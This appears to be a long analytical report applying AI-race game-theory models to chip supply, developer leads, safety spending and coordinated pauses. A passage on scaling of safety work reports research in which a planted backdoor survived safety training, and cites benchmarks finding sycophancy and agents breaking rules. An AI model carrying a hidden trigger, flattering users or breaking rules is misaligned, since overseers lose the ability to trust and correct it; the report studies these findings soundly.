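Using the rule s = Δ/e requires converting a lead in months to the model's scale. Suppose full precautions add 12 months to a developer's work. When enmity is 1, a leader 12 months ahead then takes full precautions, and one with a shorter lead takes a proportional share of them. The leads below come from the December 2025 compute estimates, converted to months by assuming that compute grows fourfold a year.

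| Who gains 50% more compute | Lead (months) | Leader's safety if full safety takes 12 months | 6 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| OpenAI, the leader | 4.3 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Anthropic | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Extra chips for the leader raise its safety about fivefold. Extra chips for Anthropic cut safety to a quarter of its starting value, because Anthropic overtakes OpenAI by only a small margin. Extra chips for SpaceXAI don't change safety, because the top two stay where they were.

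Counting the developers within six months of first place would give a different ranking. Only the SpaceXAI delivery raises that count, so by this measure it is the most dangerous and the Anthropic delivery is harmless. When capabilities are known, the model supports ranking the deliveries by the size of the lead instead.

These figures show direction and are not forecasts. A safety of 0.07 literally means a 93% chance of disaster, but that level follows directly from the assumed 12 months, which nobody has measured. Assuming 6 or 24 months instead doubles or halves every entry but doesn't change their order. A lead in compute is also only a rough guide to a lead in capability.

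Errors in the compute estimates also affect the safety value. At the top of Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI, the company leads Google DeepMind by 2.8 months and its safety is 0.23. At the bottom, Google DeepMind leads by 2.0 months and its safety is 0.17. Both values are higher than the starting value of 0.07, which is close to the lowest that the estimates allow. This is because the central estimates put the two companies almost level, so an error in either direction widens the gap between them.

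An enmity (e) of 1 is also the harshest value in the model. Suppose a developer gains 1 from winning, gets nothing if a rival succeeds, and loses 9 in a disaster. On the model's scale, where disaster is 0 and winning is 1, a rival's success is worth 0.9, so e is 0.1. With the same 0.8-month lead, the leader's safety rises from 0.07 to about 0.7. Developers' beliefs about how bad a disaster would be can therefore affect safety more than any of the chip deliveries in the table.

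*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about two states that can either pause or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level and fear catastrophe less than defeat, racing is the only stable outcome. When they fear catastrophe enough, both pause. In between, the outcome can depend on trust, because each would pause if it expected the other to. In a fourth case, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. In the original model the laggard never gets that chance, because the leader always goes just fast enough to stay in front.

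### Does knowing more raise the danger?

Armstrong and colleagues were most surprised to find that information can increase the risk. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 0.33 if each knows only its own, and 0.42 if each knows both. If that held for real developers, public benchmarks and compute databases would be dangerous.

The paper's formulas limit the claim. When enmity and μ are both 0.5, the risk is 0.67 with public knowledge and 0.78 with private knowledge. Risk is always lowest when teams know nothing, but whether secrecy about rivals reduces it depends on how hostile the teams are.

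Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed a different assumption. In the original model, a team with a slightly higher score wins for certain. They let luck play a part in a race between two states:

chance of winning = 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

The number m is the race's *decisiveness*. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 2 and a 65% chance when m is 6. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the original one, in which the higher score always wins.

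In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if m is above 6, and is safer below that. At the far extreme of m, where luck disappears, the original formulas give a risk of 0.49 for both, so even then there is little reason for secrecy in this example. Knowing nothing is at least as safe as private knowledge at every value of m.

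How states respond to learning a rival's capabilities depends on the size of the gap. States that discover they are far apart have less reason to compete, because the laggard sees that cutting corners won't be enough, while states that discover they are close cut corners heavily. When luck matters more, a small advantage in score is worth less, so close rivals that know each other's capabilities quickly become more careful. When each state knows only its own capabilities, a weak state never learns that it is too far behind to win, and it keeps taking risks in the hope that its rival is weak too.

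Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with four historical cases. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. The Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, by contrast, publicly revealed a close race, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa kept its nuclear programme secret and didn't set off a race with its rivals. Most states that know they are far behind in nuclear weapons, such as Brazil and Argentina, have stayed out of the race. The cases are weak evidence for the mechanism, since the researchers chose them as illustrations and didn't measure how much safety each state gave up.

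Luck also softens the lead rule. When two rivals are exactly level, the original rule gives a safety of zero. In the revised model, each chooses 2/(me), which is 0.33 if m is 6 and enmity is 1. Solving the revised model for the top two developers with those values, and again assuming that full safety takes 12 months, gives the following:

| Who gains 50% more compute | Leader's safety, original rule | Leader's safety, m = 6 |
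|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or SpaceXAI | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| OpenAI | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Anthropic | 0.02 | 0.34 |

The order stays the same, but the differences shrink. Extra chips for Anthropic nearly eliminated safety under the original rule, but now lower it by only 0.02. The argument that a closer race is much more dangerous therefore depends on the assumption that small leads decide who wins.

Whether they do is uncertain for frontier AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the technology is an improved version of an existing one and developers know how to turn resources into progress. Language models partly fit that description, because more compute reliably makes them better. But the data from Mertens and colleagues showed that a developer with slightly more compute can easily end up with the weaker model. The risk in Gan's scenario also depends on how large the advantage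 of arriving early is. Halving that advantage lowers the catastrophe probability for three labs from 75% to 49%.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a version of their model in which the loser contributes to the danger, for example because its tests can go wrong before the race ends. This makes the race riskier whatever the states know, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. If the winner and loser matter equally and enmity is 1, states that don't know any capabilities, including their own, choose half as much safety as they would if only the winner mattered. This version fits AI companies better than the original, since trailing developers also train and release powerful models.

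A long lead may also be less reassuring if a trailing developer can cause harm. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, however, the same paper finds that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high. An analyst should be more cautious about calling a long lead safe if trailing developers would see the leader's victory as a catastrophe.

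### Prices, entry, repeated play and customers

The original model leaves out prices. Developers pay nothing for capability, and precautions slow them down but don't cost money. In the model, cheaper chips can therefore affect safety only by changing who is ahead and by how much. If every developer gains the same amount of capability, the lead and the predicted safety stay the same, even though a lower price might change how developers divide their budgets. Models that include the price of compute can give a different answer.

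It also takes the number of teams as given, so teams cannot enter or exit. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their version and note that a state facing real costs might stay out of the race. This limit matters here because chip supply may help determine who competes at all. Teams in these models cannot do what SpaceX did when it rented Colossus 1 to a stronger rival instead of using it to catch up.

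Developers release a new AI model every few months, but the teams in the race model choose their level of safety only once. *To regulate or not* (2019), by Han and colleagues, divides the race into many rounds. In each round, a developer that follows safety procedures pays a cost and moves more slowly than one that ignores them. Because developers can respond to each other between rounds, one may stay careful for as long as its rival does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, studies two firms that choose their speed at every moment. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and holding back are equilibria, so the same chips, leads and dangers can produce either outcome, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

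**Customers** who avoid unsafe products are missing too. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds them to a race over many rounds in which two teams share the market in proportion to their speed. A team that ignores safety may be found out, and then it earns nothing from the market. If such a team is 1.5 times as fast as a careful rival, it gets 60% of the market instead of half. Leaving aside the cost of precautions and the value of finishing first, that gain is wiped out if the chance of being found out is above one in six. This restraint is weaker for risks that customers can't detect until a model is in wide use, or that fall on people who didn't buy it.

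Finally, the original model has a single winner, while real AI companies can share a market for years. Enmity accounts for part of this, because low enmity means that second place is still worth a lot. Bova and colleagues use this to study an agreement in which the winner gives away a share of its profits. If the winner gives half to causes that the companies value as much as their own profits, effective enmity halves. In the running example, that would raise the leader's safety from 0.07 to 0.14, the same as doubling its lead. Gan models partial wins more directly by making the prize only half of the total value at stake, so every surviving lab keeps something. But Gan's labs earn no revenue from customers during the race, so neither model includes the income that a developer would risk by releasing an unsafe product.

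## Working out what cheaper compute does to safety spending

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, capability costs nothing. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) instead models developers as buying compute at a price r per unit and splitting it between performance and safety. In this model, a price cut can change the risk even if every developer gains equally. Whether the risk rises or falls depends mainly on how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises.

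### Performance, safety and the chance of winning

A developer that puts X_p units of compute into performance and X_s units into safety gets

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is performance, and s is the odds against the developer causing a disaster. An s of 19 means odds of 19 to 1, or a 5% chance of disaster. B and A measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The exponents β and α set how quickly returns diminish. With an exponent of 0.5, four times the compute gives twice the result.

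The remaining parameter, θ, is the *safety-performance tradeoff*. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the developer adds safety compute. If θ is 0, performance has no effect on safety. θ can be negative when only safe products perform well in the market. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were capable and safe.

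A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's performance:

q_i = p_i / (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n)

With performance of 3 against 1, the stronger developer wins 75% of the time. The winner receives a prize worth 1, but only if nobody causes a disaster. After a disaster, every developer pays a cost d. If σ is the probability that there is no disaster, a developer's expected payoff is

σ × q − (1 − σ) × d − r × (X_s + X_p)

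In the main version, every developer is a separate source of danger, so σ is the product of all their chances of staying safe. If five developers each have 19 to 1 odds of staying safe, the chance of a disaster is 23%. In a second version, only the winner can cause a disaster.

Developers do too little safety work because it protects everyone, while performance work raises their own chances of winning at their rivals' expense. *Safety and performance with competing managers*, a blog post on the same model, gives an example in which two developers both take a dangerous gamble and each has an expected payoff of 0.75, although each would get 1 if neither gambled.

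### When a lower price raises the risk

Substituting the performance function into the safety function gives

s = (A / B^θ) × X_s^α × X_p^(−θβ)

Suppose a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by c. The odds of safety then change by a factor of

c^(α − θβ)

This is less than 1 if θβ is greater than α. Developers buy more compute when it gets cheaper, so for identical developers a price cut lowers safety if and only if

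θ > α/β

If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is 1. Doubling all compute multiplies the odds of safety by 0.84 when θ is 1.5 and by 1.19 when θ is 0.5. Odds of 19 to 1 would become about 16 to 1 in the first case and 23 to 1 in the second.

In the running example, a 50% gain for all five developers left the gaps between them unchanged, so the lead rule predicted no change in safety. Here, the same gain does change safety. If each developer starts with odds of 19 to 1 against disaster and keeps the same split between safety and performance, the combined chance of disaster rises from 23% to 25% when θ is 1.5, but falls to 21% when θ is 0.5.

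Developers may also change their split. The next table shows the model's solution for two identical developers, with A at 10, B at 1 and a disaster in which each developer loses as much as the prize is worth.

| θ | Price of compute | Share of compute spent on safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 40% | 10.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 44% | 11.6% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 61% | 26.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 56% | 24.5% |

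The two values of θ give different starting risks only because of the units chosen for performance, so risk should be compared between the two prices at each value of θ. Halving the price roughly doubles the compute that each developer buys. When θ is 1.5, developers respond to the greater danger by giving safety a larger share of their compute, but this offsets only about half of the added risk. When θ is 0.5, they give safety a smaller share and the risk still falls. An analyst who judged risk only by safety's share of compute would wrongly conclude that it fell in the first case and rose in the second.

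The changes are also small. Even a halving of the price moves the risk by less than three percentage points in this example.

Better safety methods also lead labs to speed up, which offsets part of the benefit. In Gan's model of a race between three labs, if safety research yields 25% more knowledge, the labs raise the share of compute they use for capability research from 50% to 61%. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 66%, whereas it would have fallen to 63% if they had kept that share at 50%.

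### Discounts for one developer

Suppliers don't have to charge everyone the same price. Jensen and colleagues note that cloud companies regularly give particular customers better terms, and cite OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. They find that a modest discount for one of two identical developers reduces safety unless θ is low, but a very large discount increases it. With a very large discount, the favoured developer has so much cheap compute that its rival can hardly compete, so it can be careful and still win.

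The size of discount needed can be very large. This table uses the same values as before, with θ at 1.5.

| Who gets cheaper compute | Favoured developer's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 10.9% |
| Both, at half price | 50% | 11.6% |
| One, at half price | 57% | 11.1% |
| One, at a sixth of the price | 67% | 10.9% |
| One, at a fortieth of the price | 80% | 9.3% |

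A discount for one developer does harm until it reaches about 85%. Other values of A, B and d would change that figure, but Jensen and colleagues also found a dip followed by a slow recovery. In their model, the chance of disaster approaches zero as the favoured developer's price does. That result requires that the developer lose something in a disaster and that the prize stay fixed, because a developer that valued better AI for its own sake would keep spending on performance after its rivals had dropped out.

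Jensen and colleagues also model developers that differ in productivity, giving one twice the other's B and letting either one buy compute at half price. When θ is low, giving the discount to the less productive developer is better for safety. The two become more evenly matched, but neither gives up much safety in response. When θ is high, close rivals cut back on safety, so it is better to give the discount to the more productive developer. That discount is better than none when θ is moderately high, but at still higher values no discount is best.

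If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the more productive developer is better whenever θ is above −1, which is true in nearly every plausible case.

In the model, a supplier should favour the developer that worries most about safety only under narrow conditions. Suppose one developer correctly believes that safety is expensive to achieve, while its rival believes it is cheap. A discount for the worried developer is the better choice if only the winner can cause a disaster and the disagreement is large enough. If the disagreement is small, a discount for the complacent one can be better.

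When two developers agree about the cost of safety but one thinks a disaster would be twice as bad as the other does, giving the discount to the *less* worried developer is safer for many parameter values. That developer is more likely to cut corners under pressure, and the discount relieves that pressure. The more worried developer gives up less safety when it falls behind.

### Matching the cases to chip deals

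| Chip deal | Case in the model | Low θ | High θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, AMD and Amazon undercut Nvidia for every customer | Lower price for all | Safer | Less safe |
| A supplier's guarantee lowers one developer's borrowing costs | Modest discount for one | Safer | Usually less safe |
| A chip designer supplies its own lab at cost | Large discount for one | Safer | Safer only if rivals can barely compete |
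| A supplier backs a weaker developer | Discount for the less productive | Better than backing the stronger one | Worse than backing the stronger one |

Broadcom's support for Anthropic belongs in the second row, because cheaper borrowing lowers the cost of each unit of compute.

Google DeepMind comes closest to the third row. Google's TPUs cost it about a sixth of what Nvidia's customers pay for similar speed, roughly the point at which the harm ended in the example. But Google pays for buildings and electricity like everyone else, so its discount on compute as a whole is smaller. Google also can't rent out the TPUs that DeepMind uses, and with that lost rent included, DeepMind's compute may not be very cheap.

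For the last row, an analyst needs to know which developers get more performance from each unit of compute. If Anthropic's rise to first place reflects higher productivity and not just more chips, and if θ is high, a discount for Anthropic does less harm than the same discount for SpaceXAI. Chinese developers also get a lot of performance from little compute, but whatever part of that performance comes from distillation wouldn't grow in proportion to their chips.

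The model assumes that anyone can buy unlimited compute at the going price, but real developers have to wait for chip packaging, memory and power. When chips are scarce, an analyst should look at how much more compute each developer ends up using, because a lower list price has no effect if developers can't get the chips.

### What the model leaves out

Jensen and colleagues could not find a general algebraic solution to the model, so they used a program that starts from a guess at each developer's choices, replaces them with the best responses to the other developers' choices, and repeats until the choices stop changing. They tested each claim on many combinations of parameter values and accepted it if it held in all of them. The claims are therefore patterns found in a computer model and have not been proven, and most of the checks involved two developers. The scaling argument behind the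 θ > α/β rule does not depend on the number of developers, but the results about discounts might be different with five.

No developer can enter or fully leave the race in the model, so it can't show whether cheaper chips would attract a new one. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) does study entry, and finds that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But firms may also hold back and let rivals experiment, so that too few enter. Even if cheaper chips made entry affordable, a firm might still prefer to wait and learn from others' accidents.

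Customers are also missing. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and paying customers, starting from 50%, 5% and 45%. The lab can do more safety research without slowing down by taking the compute from customers. The model covers an 18-month period in which AI takes over more and more of AI research. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received in that period, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, and every new capability still arrives on its original date.

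A lab can reduce risk by moving compute from customers to safety or by slowing capability research. Gan finds that, for the same reduction in risk, the first option harms customers less only if capability research uses less than about 64% of total compute. One frontier lab's 2026 accounts put at least 73% of its compute spending outside paying customers, and for such a lab, slowing capability research harms customers less. Cheaper chips could ease the choice by letting a lab expand customer service, safety and capability research together, but a lab in a close race might put all of the extra compute into capability research.

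### Splitting a fixed pool among more firms

The sign of the effect depends on technology in the compute-price model, but on the number of firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). Firms in the second model compete to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe.

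If the industry's total resources are fixed and more firms share them, each firm puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. In the running example, the five developers' 6.1 million H100e average about 1.2 million each. If a sixth developer joined and the same chips were divided equally, each would have about 1 million. When new accelerators compete with Nvidia's for the same factory capacity and go to new developers, more firms share the same total compute.

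Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI less dangerous only when there are few enough firms that achieving AGI has a positive expected value for them. With more firms than that, extra resources make AGI more dangerous.

The cutoff number of firms depends on how they weigh success against catastrophe. If a firm thinks catastrophe would be as bad as success would be good, achieving AGI no longer has positive expected value once the chance of catastrophe reaches 50%. The cutoff is then the number of firms at which competition pushes the chance that high. Firms that feared catastrophe more would tolerate less danger.

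Firms keep racing above the cutoff because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win, as Dziuda points out in an explanation published by UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three researchers work. This would explain why executives warn about AI while investing billions in it. A simpler explanation would be that each believes their own company would be more careful than the others, so their behaviour is weak evidence that the industry is past the cutoff.

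Applied to chip supply, the model implies that extra compute for a few existing developers is better than chips that bring in many new ones. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and capability. Jensen and colleagues would accept that support only if θ was low or the chips went to the right developer.

New developers may also bring their own chips rather than take a share of a fixed supply. Racing can still intensify, as it does in the main scenario of Gan's model, where no lab loses compute when another joins.

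### When buyers reward safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion by studying competition among the firms that buy AI models. In the paper's setup, one provider sells access to its model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the agency and the provider can pay for extra safety training to prevent this.

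The provider bears none of the cost of accidents, but a safer model is worth more to the agencies, so it can charge them higher fees. Its training also benefits every buyer at once, which makes the investment more profitable as the number of buyers grows. With a flat subscription fee, and as long as the buyers still do some safety training themselves, the provider's investment is proportional to

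m^(1/(1 − ρ))

where m is the number of buyers and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's training carries over to their tasks. If ρ is 0.5, twice as many buyers lead to four times the investment.

When there are few buyers, adding another can reduce the total amount of safety training. Buyers cut their own training as the provider does more, and competition lowers their profits, which gives each of them less reason to invest. Once the provider does so much safety training that the buyers stop their own, additional buyers increase the total. If the provider charges by usage and the buyers' products are already near substitutes, making them more similar lowers the provider's investment.

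Cheaper chips affect safety spending here by reducing the cost of running the AI model. Chip buyers then sell more and use the model more, so the same accident rate costs them more in total, and safety training brings a larger return. The opposite happens when θ is high in the compute-price model.

The two results are compatible because they concern different dangers. Tsoy's model covers frequent, visible mistakes and leaves out catastrophic risk. It also has only one provider, so nobody is racing to build the underlying model. Cheaper chips could make chatbots more reliable while encouraging their developers to take greater risks with more powerful systems. Even for everyday mistakes, the provider may invest less than would be best for the industry, because its fees capture only part of the benefit.

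### Which value of θ is realistic

Nobody has measured θ for a frontier model, but an analyst can do without its exact value. Rearranging the safety function shows how much safety compute a developer needs to keep its odds constant as it spends more on performance:

X_s grows in proportion to X_p^(θβ/α)

Safety compute has to grow faster than performance compute if the exponent θβ/α is above 1, or equivalently if θ > α/β. A researcher can test this by making models of several sizes equally safe and measuring how fast the compute required rises.

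In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) did this for several kinds of failure in open models. Canale measured resistance to hostile inputs by reanalysing public data on text classifiers from the Pythia family of language models, and took the other measurements from Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters.

| Failure to remove | Exponent | Safety compute needed for a model ten times as large |
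|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on a classifier | 0.60 | 4.0 times |
| False answers | −0.05 | 0.9 times |
| Risky stated attitudes | 0.48 | 3.0 times |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 0.89 | 7.8 times |

All four exponents are below 1, which suggests that cheaper compute would make models safer. Because these exponents use model size instead of compute, comparing them with 1 is a stricter test than necessary. If a developer increases training data in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of size, and the exponent would have to exceed 2 for cheaper compute to make models less safe.

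This is still weak evidence for a low θ at the frontier. Canale counts the sycophancy result as undetermined, and adding two more runs at the largest size changed it from 0.89 to 0.83. For false answers and risky attitudes, the exponent climbed towards 1 among the larger models. All the measurements cover failures the researcher could see and train against. Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger switches on. Training on 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour when the trigger was known, but it survived safety training at four of the five model sizes when the trigger was unknown.

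Small models can also give a misleadingly low exponent. Suppose that one failure accounts for 90% of the safety work in a small model and has an exponent of 0.5, while another accounts for 10% and has an exponent of 1.2. The total initially grows with an exponent of 0.57. In a model a thousand times as large, the second failure accounts for most of the work, and the exponent is 1.15. Canale proves that the fastest-growing failure eventually determines the total, so a single fast-growing risk could push θ above the threshold even if most risks became easier to handle.

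Researchers have more often compared the safety scores of finished models. The results vary by family and by test:

- Models' Arena ratings have a correlation of only about 0.10 with safety in *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous actions.
- Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 adds 0.71 points for capability in *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test involving human rights, but takes 0.09 points off the score for avoiding harm.
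- *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that Google's larger Gemini 2.5 model was more sycophantic than the smaller one, while in the next generation the larger models were slightly less so.
- *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared a small and a large model in each of two families. The larger model broke more rules in one family and fewer in the other.

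The answer can also depend on which models are compared. Among 21 models in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the more capable ones tended to be less misaligned, with a correlation of −0.45. Adding 19 newer models weakened the correlation to −0.16.

Comparisons like these don't measure θ, because developers do different amounts of safety work on different models. Suppose a developer quadruples both its performance compute and its safety compute, and its safety score stays the same. In the compute-price model, this means θ is exactly at the threshold. If safety compute had only doubled, an unchanged score would mean θ was below the threshold. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use for safety, so outsiders can't tell these cases apart.

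Scale can change the direction of the effect. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) reports that, among eight Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, those that scored higher on reasoning scored lower on truthfulness (a correlation of −0.99). In larger models from other families, the two improved together. Careful selection of training data removed the conflict in Qwen3 models of every size tested. If that result is typical, θ depends on how a developer trains its models and can change when methods improve.

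Some apparent gains in safety come from competence alone. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 18 open models on planning physical tasks for robots. As the models got larger, their awareness of danger improved only about a sixth as fast as their ability to produce a workable plan. The larger models produced more safe plans mainly because more of their plans worked. An estimate of θ based on the number of safe outcomes would therefore be too low.

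Better evidence would come from training models of several sizes, up to the frontier, with several amounts of safety compute at each size. Varying safety compute at a fixed size would give α, and measuring how much safety compute each size needs to reach the same safety target would give θβ/α. The target should include failures the safety team doesn't know about in advance, such as backdoors planted by someone else. The experiment would need repeating as methods change, and only frontier developers have the models to run it at full scale.

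## Judging whether a leader can still slow the pace

Even a developer that wants more time for safety may be unable to take it, because it can slow down on its own and stay in first place only if its lead is longer than the delay. But any developer close enough to threaten the others can make them hurry by releasing a stronger model, even if it is in third place.

If new chips help the runner-up catch up, the leader is less able to slow down. It is no less able to make others hurry, and more companies gain that ability if the chips bring trailing developers within reach of first place. If the leader gets the chips, it can delay longer without losing its lead, and rivals that fall too far behind may stop responding to its releases.

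The table shows how many rivals would overtake a leader during a pause, based on the December 2025 compute estimates. It treats a month of compute as a month of progress and assumes that the rivals keep going at full speed.

| Who gains 50% more compute | Leader | Overtaken by, in a 2-month pause | 4 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or all five | OpenAI | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 1 |
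| Anthropic | Anthropic | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SpaceXAI | OpenAI | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Extra chips for SpaceXAI made no difference under the rule that links safety to the size of the lead, because they didn't change the lead. They do matter for a six-month pause, because they raise the number of companies that would need to pause with OpenAI from three to four.

Developers talk about even longer delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. On the starting estimates, all four rivals would overtake OpenAI within a year, so a delay that long requires them to slow down too.

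### When two rivals can pause together

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when two profit-seeking firms would slow down together without a government forcing them to. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

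There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk stays level or grows as the distance increases. A pause doesn't end the danger at once, because the existing models stay above the threshold until safety catches up. A disaster would end both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns

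profit = e^(αA − βB)

where α is larger than β, so equal progress makes both firms richer.

Firms can also *pace*, which means advancing along the threshold at speed g without any risk. Compared with pacing, racing makes a firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) if its rival races too, and by (1 − g)α if the rival's speed doesn't change. If the risk above the threshold is a constant λ, there are three cases:

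- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. A firm that is ahead then gains by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that never does.

When the risk grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the constant risk that would make racing equally valuable.

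In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1, and the equivalent constant risk is 0.9. One firm starts slightly ahead, exactly on the threshold. With the danger and the lead held fixed, its best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If it expects the rival to slow down after catching up, it does best to slow down immediately. If it expects the rival to race whatever happens, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to it and racing is worth 0.3448, so it races.

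Game theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* applies the idea to a single choice between building superintelligent AI and holding off. If winning is worth W and a catastrophe costs D, a side whose rival holds off should do the same when the chance of catastrophe is above

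W / (W + D)

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%. How bad losing would be doesn't affect the threshold, because neither side loses if both hold off. Each side needs assurance that the other is holding off.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. In Tan's model, a catastrophe would hurt both players whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out when a player compares deploying first with waiting, and a worse catastrophe doesn't restrain either player. The conclusions differ because Tan assumes the rival is already racing and will deploy anyway, so waiting protects nobody, while Fudenberg and Koh assume firms can watch each other and stop together.

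### What breaks a shared pause

Fudenberg and Koh prove that no threat or promise can keep two evenly matched firms from racing if the risk is below the lower cut-off and the firms care little enough about the distant future. When safety has fallen far behind, even the leader keeps racing, because a pause would mean a long wait at continuing risk.

A leader with a long lead may still choose not to slow down. If it waits for its rival, it gives up the extra profit from being ahead, and waiting becomes less attractive the further back the rival is. The original race model left out this cost because its leader could take more care and still win.

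The model doesn't include chips, but more compute for both firms would presumably raise their top speed, which could end a shared slowdown without changing either firm's lead. With α and β as before, a constant risk of 0.6, and safety advancing at 0.5, pacing is an equilibrium at a top speed of 1, where the lower cut-off is 0.5. If the top speed rises to 1.25, the cut-off rises to 0.75 and permanent pacing is no longer an equilibrium. Speeding up safety research by the same 25% would lower the cut-off only to 0.625, and restoring the equilibrium would take a 30% speed-up.

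Secrecy makes pacing harder too. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before it deploys them. A firm can use that time to race in secret and build a lasting lead before its rival finds out. Pacing survives any delay when the risk is above the upper cut-off. If the risk is between the cut-offs and never exceeds the upper one, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough.

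With the values from the earlier example and a discount rate of 3, the formula gives a longest workable delay of 0.61 units of time at a constant risk of 0.9, and 0.09 at a risk of 0.6. These units don't correspond to calendar time, but the limit is about seven times as long at the higher risk, so a pause remains workable only with much less secrecy when the danger is smaller.

Real developers sometimes keep capabilities hidden for a while, as Anthropic did for six weeks with Claude Mythos Preview. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that OpenAI would match the commitment. If these evaluators tell rivals enough to show whether each company is keeping its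 word, they could help a joint slowdown more than a small change in any company's lead would.

### How much of the hurry comes from rivalry

Gan's model of identical labs puts numbers on the reasons for racing. Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. The measure is cumulative hazard, in which a risk of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, or about an 11% chance of catastrophe. Each of three racing labs requires a reduction of about 8.3 percentage points in that total, which has three parts:

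- 0.25 points come from discounting, because later profits are worth less.
- 0.50 points come from harm to others, because each lab ignores what its own speed could cost the other two.
- 7.5 points come from the contest, because a later arrival lowers the lab's chance of winning the commercial prize.

A rule that set one pace for all three labs would require only the 0.25 points, because it would account for the harm to every lab and an equal delay wouldn't change any lab's chance of winning.

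The next table follows the labs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| How the labs choose their pace | Compute used for capability research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
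| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

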